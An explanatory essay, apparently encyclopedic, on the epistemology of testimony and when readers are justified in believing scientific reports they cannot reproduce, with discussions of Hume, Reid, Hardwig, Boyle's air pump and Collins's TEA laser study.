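# Justified belief from reports and records that others cannot reproduce

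## What it means for a report to be impossible to check by repetition

A report is impossible to check by repetition, for a particular reader, when that reader cannot redo the work behind it. Examples include a historian's account of a battle, a hospital's record of an epidemic, and a physics paper about a measurement that took years and a building full of equipment. The question of when people may believe such reports belongs mainly to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. Within it, the epistemology of testimony deals with beliefs people form from what others tell them. Philosophers of science and statisticians have worked on the related question of what scientists learn by repeating a study and what they can conclude when nobody has repeated it. The problem now also arises with AI developers' published accounts of how they trained and tested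 their models, since few outsiders could redo that work.

People normally rely on other people's word, in science as much as anywhere. Lipton (1998) observed in *The Epistemology of Testimony* that even the belief that the earth is round almost always depends on testimony, and that people need others' help to know their own birthdays.

Suppose a laboratory mixes two solutions, leaves them overnight, and reports that the mixture had set into crystals by morning. The laboratory does this once, and a reader of the report cannot repeat it, for whatever reason.

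### The basic terms

Testimony is any spoken or written statement that someone offers as true, such as the laboratory's sentence that the mixture set into crystals. It need not be formal or given in court. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that it happens whenever one person tells another something. Some philosophers define it more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady required the speaker to have the relevant competence and the statement to bear on a question still open. Elizabeth Fricker, by contrast, put no restriction on the subject or on the speaker's position. The broad definition suits scientific reports better, because the speaker's competence is often what the reader wants to determine.

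The same encyclopedia entry also discusses reports by groups, using the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's example of the UN Population Commission, which has 47 members and released a report on population indicators in 2002. The members had divided the work, so the report could include a claim that combined figures from several regions even though no single member had believed it beforehand. Philosophers disagree about whether the group itself testifies in such a case or only some person on its behalf. The same question arises for most laboratory papers, since they have several authors.

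Documentation is the recorded material that shows how people did a piece of work and what resulted. In the crystal case, it consists of the notebook, the temperature log and a photograph of the flask. The US National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recommended that researchers supply their data, their methods and a description of the computing environment. The political scientist Gary King proposed in 1995 that such a record is sufficient if a third party could replicate the work without asking the author for anything more (quoted in Barba, *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, 2018). A record can meet this standard even if a particular reader lacks the money or practical skill to repeat the work.

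A belief is justified when it is reasonable or well supported. A reader who has seen a laboratory's last twenty reports hold up is justified in believing the twenty-first, even if that report turns out to be false. A person can also be justified in a belief without having argued for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of five plus five equals ten, which most people believe with perfect justification but have never tried to defend. Philosophers disagree about what justification depends on. Internalists hold that it depends only on things within the believer's mind. Externalists also count outside facts, such as whether the process that produced the belief usually produces true beliefs. For them, the laboratory's actual reliability may matter even if the reader has no way to assess it.

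Knowledge requires truth as well as belief, because nobody can know something false. On the traditional account, it also requires justification. A technician who watched the crystals form knows that they formed. Nearly all epistemologists now think these three conditions are not enough, because a belief can meet them all and still be true only by luck.

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have, as when the reader learns that somebody had left crystals from an earlier job in the flask. The standard example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* is a person who sees a widget, believes it is blue, and then learns that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but the person has lost the reason for thinking so. Some writers also use the word for an undiscovered fact that leaves the belief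 reasonable but keeps it from being knowledge.

### Reproduction, replication and the words for them

A rerun repeats a reported procedure, in whole or in part. Reproduction is a rerun that gets the reported result again from the same data with the same method or code, as when a colleague measures the crystal in the laboratory's photograph and gets the same size. Replication means doing the study again with newly gathered data, so a colleague who mixes fresh solutions and waits overnight is attempting a replication.

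Barba traces the first of these ideas to Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who used computers to turn recordings of seismic waves into images of the ground below. By 1990 he was requiring his doctoral students to prepare their theses so that a colleague could regenerate the final figures with a single command, without setting off new seismic waves. In 2006 Roger Peng and colleagues, who worked in epidemiology, reserved the word "replication" for studies in which independent investigators collect independent data. The National Academies made the same distinction.

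Other fields drew the line between "reproduce" and "replicate" elsewhere, or not at all. King used "replicate" for both. Chris Drummond swapped the two terms in a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper, and Barba notes that his only defence was that he thought it reasonable. Other authors followed him. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, adopted much the same reversed usage in 2016 for the badges it puts on papers whose results others have confirmed. In 2020 it announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* that it was switching the definitions to match the rest of science. So a badge for reproduced results from 2019 means that a second team built its own software and data, while the same badge from 2021 means that the team used the original authors' materials. In psychology, the large "Reproducibility Projects" collect new data from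 new participants. A reader who sees that somebody "reproduced" a finding therefore learns little until they check what the second team did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* points out that people who call a study replicable may mean that others can repeat the procedure, or that repeating it produces the same result. A study can be replicable in the first sense but not the second. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that he took as evidence for extrasensory perception. Other researchers followed his procedure in three independent studies, and none of them found his result.

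In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) found a larger-scale example of the gap between repeating a procedure and getting the same result. They attempted replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers, with samples large enough that a typical attempt had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. They could repeat each procedure at least closely enough to try, and they found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151 of the claims, or 55 percent. The success rate depended on what counted as the same result, with estimates ranging from 28.6 to 74.8 percent across thirteen methods of judging success.

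A failed replication is therefore still a check, though people may disagree about what it means. An uncheckable report, such as the crystal report, leaves readers with no second run to interpret.

### Why a reader may be unable to rerun a study

Five obstacles account for most cases. They often occur together, and they differ a good deal in whom they stop.

Some reports can't be checked by repetition because they describe events that happen only once. Barba cites the view of Peng and colleagues that epidemiological studies are often impossible to replicate, for instance when they rely on data that researchers gathered during an outbreak of infectious disease. A later outbreak can test a general claim about the disease, but it can't show how many people fell ill in the first one. Anyone who has the original data can still reproduce the analysis, which is why Peng and colleagues proposed that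 as an attainable minimum. Neither check is possible for the hadith, the reports of what the prophet Muhammad said and did, because the events are over and there is no dataset to analyse again.

Cost keeps more readers from repeating a study than the uniqueness of what was studied does, though it rarely stops everyone. Few people who read about a promising result in preclinical medicine, the laboratory work that comes before trials in patients, could pay for a second study. Amgen, a drug company with a commercial interest in the answer, could, and it carried out a set of such replications. About 11 percent succeeded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on reproducibility.

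A reader may also lack the skill to repeat the work. Measuring the fine-structure constant, which expresses the strength of the electromagnetic force, takes specialist training and equipment to do well. Other physicists can do it, and the National Academies use successive values from a number of laboratories to illustrate how measurements of one quantity compare over time. People who lack the skill may also try a rerun and do it badly. Allison (2019), in a presentation on the National Academies' findings, included flawed attempts among the sources of non-reproducibility. For example, a chemist in another city who gets no crystals may have made a mistake in the rerun.

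Outsiders may also be unable to repeat an analysis because the material is secret or was simply never released. A large study of the social and behavioural sciences, published in *Nature* in 2026, tested whether other researchers could get published results again from the same data. According to Western University of Health Sciences' summary, *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, most results could be reproduced when data and code were available, but most papers still did not share them. In other cases, a company owns the data, code or hardware. Only the people who hold the material can rerun the analysis. This obstacle is almost the opposite of the one an outbreak presents. Withheld data prevents reproduction, but others can still attempt replication by gathering new data if the method is described well enough. If the method is secret too, they can do neither.

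Finally, the outcome may have depended on chance. Suppose the solutions crystallise in one run out of fifty, and the laboratory happened to get that run. A competent colleague who tries ten times has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no crystals (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times), even though the original report is true. Anyone with the materials can repeat the procedure but cannot produce the outcome on demand. A milder form of this problem affects real studies. Tyner and colleagues expected some of the effects they tested to shrink even if nothing was wrong with the original work, because they had picked only positive results. Such a selection contains more than its share of results that chance had pushed upward, and these tend to fall back towards the average when the study is repeated. The National Academies advise researchers to keep the output of computational steps that involve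 chance, since nobody may be able to generate it again.

It matters which of these obstacles prevents a rerun, even to a reader who would never have done one. A laboratory that reports a one-off event or keeps its method to itself runs much less risk of exposure than one that publishes a result its competitors could test next month.

### Three questions about one report

A reader who asks whether to accept the crystal report could be asking whether they are justified in believing it, or whether, if they do believe it, they know that the crystals formed. They could also be asking whether a wider group, such as chemists, should count the result as established. People easily confuse these questions, and the answers can differ.

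An example from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on testimony, illustrates the difference between the first two. Wilma has long known Fred to be a reliable speaker. He tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day, and she believes him. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he is making it up, for the first time in his life, and Barney happens to have been there. Wilma has the same evidence and is equally careful in both versions, but she seems to know Barney's whereabouts only in the first. How much this difference should worry a reader depends on the kind of luck involved and on whether the belief could easily have been false. Philosophers discuss these conditions as veritic luck and safety.

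A claim is established when it meets a community's standards, and it can be true without meeting them. If someone flips a coin and nobody ever looks at it, it may have landed heads, but no one can establish that it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on knowledge states that "not all truths are established truths." One person can also know something that a community has no grounds to accept, as the technician who saw the crystals form would if the notebook burned the same afternoon.

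Communities have used different rules for accepting reports. According to a National Academies summary, repeating the research is one of the ways scientists confirm a new discovery. That rule is useless for the hadith, which reached later generations through a network of professional memorisers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that their acceptance depended on the chain of testimony, and scholars had to consider each link in it. A community can also have a good rule and apply it poorly. Bem's paper passed peer review at a leading psychology journal, but four journals, including that one, rejected the three unsuccessful replications on the ground that they were not original research. Another journal published them in 2012. For a time, a psychologist who relied on the leading journals could read Bem's claim but had no easy way to learn that the replications had failed.

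The reader of the crystal report has less evidence than any of these people, with only one statement about one run. A chemistry society might reasonably wait for another laboratory to confirm the result before listing the compound. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether the reader must also wait or may believe the laboratory until there is a reason to doubt it.

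## Whether a reader needs independent reasons to trust a reporter

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Thomas Reid gave the answers that most later writers have built on. Hume held in 1748 that people's confidence in testimony comes entirely from experience. They have found that witnesses are usually truthful and accurate, and they expect the same of the next witness. Reid thought that God or nature had given people a tendency to tell the truth, a tendency to believe what they hear, and some sense of when to distrust a speaker. On his account, they may rely on testimony much as they do on eyesight, without first proving that it is reliable.

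Hume's successors, called reductionists, think the justification for believing a report reduces to perception, memory and inference. On their view, a reader sees the words, remembers how often similar statements have turned out to be true, and infers that this one probably is too. Reid's successors are non-reductionists, who treat testimony as a source of justification in its own right.

### The two conditions

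The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an exact condition for each position. According to reductionists, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if two things hold:

- The hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these reasons do not themselves ultimately rest on testimony.
- The hearer has no undefeated defeater, that is, no unanswered information indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

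A defeater is undefeated if the reader has no further information that removes it. For example, a reader who learns that someone had left old crystals in the laboratory's flask has a defeater, but learning that the technician washed the flask before mixing the solutions removes it.

Reductionists, of whom Elizabeth Fricker is the best-known modern example, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a reporter. Non-reductionists such as C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge hold that a hearer is justified unless she has an undefeated defeater, meaning a reason for doubt that has not itself been overcome. In 1993, Burge argued that people are entitled to accept anything intelligible that somebody presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to, because intelligible speech normally comes from a rational source and rational sources normally present truths. Some non-reductionists,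 including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that the hearer must watch for defeaters as well as lack them.

The two sides therefore agree about a reader who has grounds for doubt, but disagree about one who has no particular reason to trust or distrust the source, such as someone who reads the crystal report and has never heard of the laboratory.

### Gullibility against regress

Reductionists' main argument is that their opponents would license gullibility:

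1. If readers need no positive reasons, they are justified in believing any report they have no reason to doubt.
2. A post by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website can be a report of that kind.
3. Believing the post on nothing more than the blogger's word would be irresponsible.
4. So readers do need positive reasons.

Non-reductionists can reply that anyone who knows what anonymous websites are like already has some reason to doubt the post. But this reply relies heavily on the reader's general knowledge about sources, which is the kind of knowledge reductionists wanted readers to use.

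The main argument on the other side, which the encyclopedia credits to Coady, combines a regress with a shortage of first-hand checks:

1. Reductionists require reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony.
2. People usually check one speaker by asking another. They confirm what Alice said by asking Bill, and they ask Carly whether Bill is reliable.
3. To check Carly they must go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or on to Donald and then to somebody else, without end.
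4. Only first-hand checks could stop the regress, and nobody has the time or resources to confirm enough of history, medicine and biology in person.
5. So if reductionists are right, people are rarely if ever justified in believing what others tell them.
6. People often are justified in believing it, so reductionists are wrong.

The force of this argument depends on what the positive reasons have to show. It is a serious problem for global reductionists, who think the hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. Fricker also objects to global reductionism on the grounds that testimony is too mixed a category to have one level of reliability. For example, people are very accurate about which music they like and much less accurate about politics.

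Local reductionists, such as Fricker, require only reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. This requirement is easier to meet in ordinary life. Someone whose friend reports getting a puppy may have visited after similar announcements and seen the animal each time, which gives them a reason to believe the friend that doesn't depend on anyone else's word. Three-year-olds are still a problem for the view, because they seem justified in believing their parents but have not lived long enough to assess them. Some philosophers also cite evidence from social psychology that people are poor at telling when a statement is false. If so, hearers may rarely have the reasons that local reductionists require, although other researchers dispute that reading of the evidence.

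A local reductionist has more trouble explaining how a reader could come to believe a specialist report. Suppose a reader trusts the crystal laboratory because its last twenty results held up. Unless the reader witnessed those confirmations, he or she learned of them from other laboratories' published reports, so the track record is itself testimony. Fricker and Peter Lipton have proposed that hearers can instead infer the best explanation of why someone made a statement, which is often that the statement is true. That may be right, but the reader's ideas about why laboratories publish things also come largely from testimony. The requirement that the reasons be free of testimony is the most demanding part of reductionism, and the rest of the position looks much more reasonable without it.

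### A stranger's directions and an alien notebook

One case used to test these positions involves a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and asks a passer-by for directions to a hotel. The passer-by says it is three blocks down the road, and most people think the traveller is justified in believing this. Non-reductionists can agree, because the traveller has no defeater. Global reductionists can agree too, provided that the traveller has first-hand grounds for thinking that people generally tell the truth. Local reductionists seem unable to agree, since the traveller knows almost nothing about this person or about how honestly people in the area answer such questions. Tim Kenyon has replied on behalf of local reductionists that the traveller can use the context. For instance, passers-by presumably know their own streets and rarely gain anything by misdirecting a tourist.

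In the other case, from Jennifer Lackey, someone walking home sees a group of aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to think this false, yet it would seem irrational to believe it. The local reductionist can explain this, because the finder has no positive reasons to trust the notebook. The global reductionist can give a similar explanation, since a lifetime's experience of human speakers is no guide to aliens. Non-reductionists seem committed to saying that the finder is justified. They could answer that the strangeness of the situation is a defeater, because marks that look like English might not mean what English words mean. They would then be relying on the finder's background knowledge, as they did with the blogger.

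The directions count against a strict local reductionism and the notebook counts against non-reductionism, so some philosophers have proposed hybrid positions. Fricker defended one in 1995, on which adults need positive reasons and young children do not. On Lackey's proposal, the speaker must be reliable and the hearer must have some reasons that do not rest on testimony, but these reasons only have to be strong enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. The finder of the notebook does not meet the hearer's requirement. The traveller meets it by knowing roughly how people behave in streets, and is justified if the passer-by is in fact reliable.

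Critics have said that such positions inherit the old objections or run into new ones. Lackey's proposal has a particular difficulty with uncheckable reports, because the reader's justification depends partly on how the laboratory worked, which the reader cannot observe. Two readers could be equally careful, yet one could lack justification because she happened to pick up a report by a sloppy laboratory. Externalists about justification accept this sort of result, but internalists do not.

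### Hardwig on evidence that no one person has

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the American philosopher John Hardwig (1985) approached the question from the practice of science. He began with things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He doubted he could ever do it for some, since he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the papers supporting his belief in relativity.

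His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, published in 1983, on the production of charmed particles (short-lived particles containing a charm quark) at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him how the work was done. The experiment was one of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and roughly 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five regional groups, looked through more than two million pictures, and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data.

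Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory as the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Bugg also expected another group to measure the particles' lifespan considerably better within three years. A physicist who tried to redo all the work alone would therefore have finished long after anyone cared about the result.

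Hardwig concludes from cases like this that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. Much of what experts believe rests on evidence that no single person holds. Calling all such beliefs irrational would be absurd, he argues, because people would then become less rational as their culture found out more. Instead of the evidence itself, the person needs good reason to think that somebody else has good reasons for the belief, or that a group has them between its members.

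The claim that the believer lacks evidence is the step most open to dispute. Hardwig argued that a reader's reasons for trusting a physicist are not evidence about the particles, since the case for the physicist's conclusion gets no stronger when one more reader hears of it. Many philosophers would answer that learning what a competent physicist concluded is good evidence, though indirect. Hardwig anticipated this objection and thought most of his argument would survive it. Whether or not the reader's reasons count as evidence, they are worth something only if the physicist's own reasons are good.

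In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig proposed the general principle that a person with good grounds for thinking someone else's belief is well supported thereby has good grounds for sharing it. He thought that anyone who rejected this principle had to say that nobody knows the results of large collaborations, that people can know a result while ignoring most of the best evidence for it, or that only the group knows it. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, points out that the corresponding principle for knowledge needs no such defence. If one physicist knows that another knows that the particles decayed, the first can infer that the particles decayed, since knowledge requires truth.

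Kappel thought the real difficulty was that members of a large project often have no adequate grounds for thinking that a distant colleague has good reasons, in which case Hardwig's principle does not apply to them. He proposed treating trust as a disposition to accept what a source says without first forming a belief about the source's reliability. Such trust can yield justified belief, he argued, if the source is competent and sincere, the hearer's trust tends to go to sources of that kind, and the hearer would stop trusting on meeting strong contrary evidence. The hearer need not select the sources personally. A reader who takes results only from journals that screen their authors may trust the right laboratories without knowing how the screening works. Kappel relied on an externalist account of justification, which he did not try to defend against its critics.

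Other philosophers think Hardwig gave up on evidence too soon. Miller and Freiman report in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* that Jonathan Adler, Fricker and Alvin Goldman replied that readers normally have plenty of indirect evidence. Readers hear the same thing from several sources, can judge whether an informant is sincere and competent, and can see how often an expert's predictions come true.

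Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, accepts that readers have such evidence but doubts that it is enough for knowledge. His example is the British astronomer Arthur Eddington, who announced in November 1919 that photographs of a solar eclipse had confirmed Einstein's general theory of relativity. The historians John Earman and Clark Glymour later argued that Eddington had discarded eighteen plates from Brazil without a scientific reason, and that the result would have favoured Newton if he had kept them. Miller imagines two newspaper readers, one in the actual world and one in a world where Eddington did the work properly. They read the same headline and form the same true belief for the same reasons, but only the second reader knows that Einstein was right. Miller concludes that the difference must lie in evidence that other people hold. The historian Daniel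 Kennefick has defended the decision to leave out the plates, but Miller finds that defence speculative. He also thinks scientists cut corners often enough that his argument doesn't depend on the Eddington case.

Miller's example is about knowledge and doesn't challenge Hardwig's point about rational belief, since the two newspaper readers are equally reasonable. A reader deciding only whether to believe an uncheckable report needs less than one who wants to know that it is true.

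### Incentives, moral trust and mere reliance

If readers must depend on scientists, they need some ground for doing so. Hardwig argued in 1991 that this ground is the scientist's character. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, lists the qualities he meant: honesty, competence, conscientiousness and the ability to assess one's own limits. One reply is that readers don't need to know anything about a scientist's character if the scientist has enough to lose. Fraud can end a career, so even a purely selfish researcher has reason to report accurately. On this account, the reader trusts the scientific community to catch and punish offenders. In 1987 Michel Blais modelled the situation as a repeated game in which researchers reward colleagues who report truthfully and punish those who do not, and he argued that this simple strategy is stable.

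Hardwig answered that "there are no 'people-proof' institutions". *Moral trust & scientific collaboration* (Frost-Arnold 2013) developed the point, arguing that incentives protect people completely only if the community always detects bad conduct and punishes it effectively, and neither is realistic. Peer reviewers assess a paper's originality and argument but do not audit each stage of the research. Some exchanges happen only once, so they do not fit a repeated game. A graduate student whose supervisor takes credit for her work may have no way to retaliate. Heavier monitoring can also backfire, because some scientists take it as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to deserve trust. Frost-Arnold concluded that scientists sometimes collaborate rationally only because they trust their colleagues' moral motives.

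Rolin also reports a different objection, from Torsten Wilholt. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much risk of error to tolerate, and that depends partly on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. An incentive to avoid fraud does not settle how much risk is acceptable, so the reader has to trust the scientist's judgement about how badly a mistake would harm other people.

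These answers show that incentives alone cannot justify trust in a reporter, but they give less support to the idea that a distant reader can rely on moral trust for the rest. Many junior scientists ask around about a prospective collaborator, as Frost-Arnold notes, but someone reading the crystal report in another country usually can't. Rolin's more moderate conclusion, that evidence about character and evidence about institutions supplement each other, seems better. When nobody can repeat the work, incentives to be honest are probably weaker than usual because researchers run less risk of exposure, though a technician may still talk or the figures may turn out not to add up.

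Margitay (2020), in *Epistemology of testimony and values in science*, proposes that readers look to the community's rules instead of the individual. Scientists mostly do not know one another well enough to judge each other's honesty, and no one could check every source. But if a community enforces norms of competent, conscientious and honest reporting, then accepting its members' reports by default is a rational policy, even for a member who follows it blindly. This non-reductionist rule is conditional, and it gives the reader no support where a community does not enforce its norms or the author does not belong to one that has them.

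In "Science Without Trust", published in *Philosophy of Science*, Edouard Machery (2025) denies that scientists need to trust each other and distinguishes trusting from relying. To trust scientists, in his sense, is to think and act on the assumption that they have good reasons for what they report. To rely on them is to assume only that they can have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager relies on hitters without trusting them to hit, since even Ty Cobb, who has the best career average, got a hit in fewer than four out of ten attempts. A lost hiker who gets directions from someone unsure of the way will follow them, but will ask again on meeting another walker. According to Machery, a scientist's reliance on a colleague is justified when it is based on cues that actually indicate the colleague's competence and intentions.

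Machery illustrates why the distinction matters with the case of a senior scientist who learned that a postdoctoral researcher in her group had been making up data. She had stopped looking at his original results once they became exciting. Machery advises her to keep working with colleagues, but to rely on them without trusting them and to check what they hand over. However, someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it might be true. That may be enough for a scientist deciding what to try next, but it doesn't give the reader of the crystal report a reason to believe that the crystals formed. Where no check of any kind is possible, the reader can't follow the second half of Machery's slogan, "Rely on, and verify". Machery also limited his argument to scientists dealing with one another and set aside what the public should do.

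### What a reader can still judge

Someone who cannot repeat a piece of work can sometimes still assess it. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, Wagenknecht (2014) used observations of research groups to distinguish two kinds of dependence on a colleague. A scientist's dependence is opaque if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part or assess it in depth, and translucent if she has that expertise but leaves the work to the colleague. Many cases fall in between. For example, a biologist may follow the outline of a statistical analysis but be unable to tell whether the statistician chose the right model.

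A chemist who reads the crystal report has a translucent dependence on the laboratory. She cannot go back to that night and watch the flask, but she can judge whether the concentrations make sense and whether such a compound should crystallise at that temperature. A lay reader can judge neither, so the dependence is wholly opaque. Wagenknecht's fieldwork, as described by Rolin and by Miller and Freiman, suggests that scientists seldom rely on personal trust alone. They question their collaborators, notice how well those collaborators explain themselves, compare what they hear with what they already know, and consider signs of standing such as a well-regarded institution.

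Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) covers the harder case of a layperson who must choose between experts who disagree. It identifies five sources of evidence the layperson might use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, the appraisals of people qualified to judge expertise (including the credentials they award), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. These sources are not equally useful when nobody can rerun the work.

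A reader who cannot reproduce a study can still find out who paid for it and who profits from the answer, and this evidence probably matters more than it does when the results can be reproduced. Hardwig observed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the matter, is covering for colleagues, or will not admit a mistake for fear of losing standing. He thought such objections count for more among laypeople than among specialists, because specialists can test a biased colleague's argument.

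Credentials can also support trust in a reporter when the report cannot be reproduced, since the people who award them have judged other work by the same person. But credentials are only as trustworthy as the institutions that award them. Miller and Freiman cite Gloria Origgi's warning that nobody is quite sure how closely prestige tracks reliability.

When a study cannot be repeated, a reader can still get some evidence from the researcher's arguments. The researcher can explain the method and answer objections, unless the method is secret. A layperson may be unable to assess the answers, but Goldman suggested that such a person can at least observe how well each expert deals with the other's criticisms. This is weak evidence, because a fluent speaker may simply be good at debating. It is also better suited to disputes about theory than to a plain question of fact, such as whether there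 were crystals in the flask, where the laboratory's argument is essentially that somebody looked.

Expert agreement usually loses the most value as evidence when others cannot reproduce a result. Goldman stressed that an additional believer adds nothing if that person would have agreed whatever the original expert said. This applies to ten chemists who accept the crystal report because they read it. If they judge the result plausible from their own knowledge of the compound, their agreement has some value, though it is better evidence that the result could have happened than that it did. Witnesses to the same unrepeatable event, such as soldiers in a battle, can still support one another's accounts if they did not get the story from each other.

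A reader can use an author's track record only if the author has also made claims that people could check. In Goldman's example, a layperson cannot follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse but can see whether it happens. If a laboratory has published twenty repeatable results and one unrepeatable one, readers have some reason to trust the unrepeatable one. They have less reason to trust it than the others, since the staff may have taken more care when they knew that competitors would test their work.

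### "I cannot check it, so I should not believe it"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Locke both considered testimony an inferior source of belief because the hearer does not personally confirm that it is accurate. Even if they are right that a first-hand check is better, the lack of one may not be a reason for disbelief.

A reader's inability to check a report is a defeater only if learning of it weakens the connection between the report and the truth. Learning about the blue light did this in the widget case, because the widget would have looked blue whatever its colour. Learning that the reader has no laboratory does not weaken the connection. The technician had already made the observation, and the crystals are no less likely to have formed because the reader cannot afford the equipment. The reader lacks one kind of support that a better-equipped person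 could have had.

If nobody can check a report and the laboratory knew this when it wrote it, the laboratory had less to fear from making a false claim. The reader therefore has less reason to trust the report, but this is not evidence that the laboratory made anything up. For example, it is not suspicious that a hospital cannot restage an epidemic it reported.

Sometimes the reason a reader cannot check a report is itself a defeater. Suppose the laboratory could release its temperature log without effort or risk but refuses, or publishes full methods for its ordinary results and withholds them only for the spectacular one. The reader then has a reason for doubt, because the laboratory chose to withhold the information. If the reader learns of an innocent explanation, such as a pending patent, the doubt shrinks or disappears. An equally uncheckable report from the hospital does not raise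 this doubt, because the hospital made no such choice.

A reductionist could grant all this and still say that the reader should not believe a report they cannot check if nothing else supports it. That is a fair point, but it changes the argument to "I cannot check it, and I have no other reason to think the source reliable, so I should not believe it". The alien notebook makes this version quite convincing. The original version lacks the second condition and rules out far too much. If it were right, people should not believe in their own birthdays, and the 99 physicists should not believe their own paper. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and argues that trust comes before distrust, both as a concept and in value. If she is right, general suspicion is not a neutral starting point.

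Whether a reader should believe the crystal report depends largely on what else the reader knows. A reader who has learned that the laboratory employs trained chemists, has nothing to sell and has had other results confirmed elsewhere may believe that the crystals formed, though less firmly than if a second laboratory had grown them. If the reader has only the one sentence and no idea who wrote it or why, they are not much better placed than the person holding the notebook, and would do better to suspend judgement.

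## What a written record conveys and what it leaves out

A full report of the crystal experiment would include what the single sentence leaves out, such as quantities and temperatures that a chemist could object to. Its wording would stay fixed, so the laboratory could not later claim to have reported something slightly different. A date would show what the laboratory had claimed before anyone else worked on the compound, and a signature would show readers whom to question. These features make carelessness and dishonesty easier to detect, though they don't guarantee that the report is true.

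### Boyle's air pump

Robert Boyle, a wealthy natural philosopher in seventeenth-century England, had to persuade readers of results that almost none of them could repeat. His air pump used a piston to draw the air out of a glass vessel of about 30 quarts, which could hold a barometer or a mouse. The machine was expensive, hard to operate and prone to leaks. In *Pump and Circumstance*, Shapin (1984) could trace at most seven such pumps anywhere, including Boyle's own, in the decade after their invention.

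Boyle did not think one man's observation was enough to establish a fact, so he ran experiments in front of audiences and named the spectators whose judgement readers would respect, such as the mathematicians John Wallis and Christopher Wren. His collaborator Robert Hooke wanted witnesses to sign a register of the proceedings. Boyle also described his methods so that others could repeat them, but seven years after the first trials he had heard of only one or two working air pumps besides his own. By the mid-1670s he was recording small details partly because he expected that many of the experiments would never be repeated.

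Shapin uses the term virtual witnessing for the method of describing an experiment so fully that readers can picture it and feel no need to attend or repeat it. Boyle wrote long sentences full of circumstantial detail, and apologised for them. He paid for engravings of the actual pump instead of a simplified diagram, and one showed a dead mouse inside the glass. He also reported leaks and failed trials, which reassured beginners whose own attempts went wrong and suggested that he was not hiding awkward results.

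A virtual witness still depends on the author's word, since a good novelist can make a reader picture an experiment that never took place. Detail supports a report indirectly, because a knowledgeable reader might find an added circumstance impossible, or Wallis might deny having seen it. An author who invents a long account also has to keep all of it consistent, and one who admits failures gives up some of the credit that a dishonest author would want. But these are only moderate reasons for belief, and a skilled liar can imitate all of them. Shapin also points out that part of Boyle's credibility came from outside the text, since everyone knew he was the son of an earl.

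Boyle wrote confidently about what he had observed but used "perhaps" and "it seems" when he discussed the causes. In his first book on the air pump, he said he would leave a visible gap on the page between his experiments and his explanations, so that a reader could accept the experiment and ignore the theory. Many modern papers put results and discussion in separate sections, which is just as useful to a reader who cannot repeat the work.

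### Seven laboratories and a laser

According to Shapin, no report can include every circumstance that might affect an experiment. The sociologist Harry Collins showed how much this can matter in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed the spread of a new kind of gas laser from a Canadian defence laboratory to Britain. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at such pressures the electric discharge tended to collapse into an arc. The Canadians avoided this by using very short pulses and sending the discharge across the line of the beam. They announced the device, the TEA laser, in early 1970, after keeping it classified for two years.

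In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Five were university departments and two belonged to the government. He interviewed their members in depth, toured the equipment, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days, and the equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000.

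Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from intermediaries who had all the details but had never built a laser.

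Scientists withheld some of the missing information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", because otherwise readers would know as much as the authors. British scientists who feared competition answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more.

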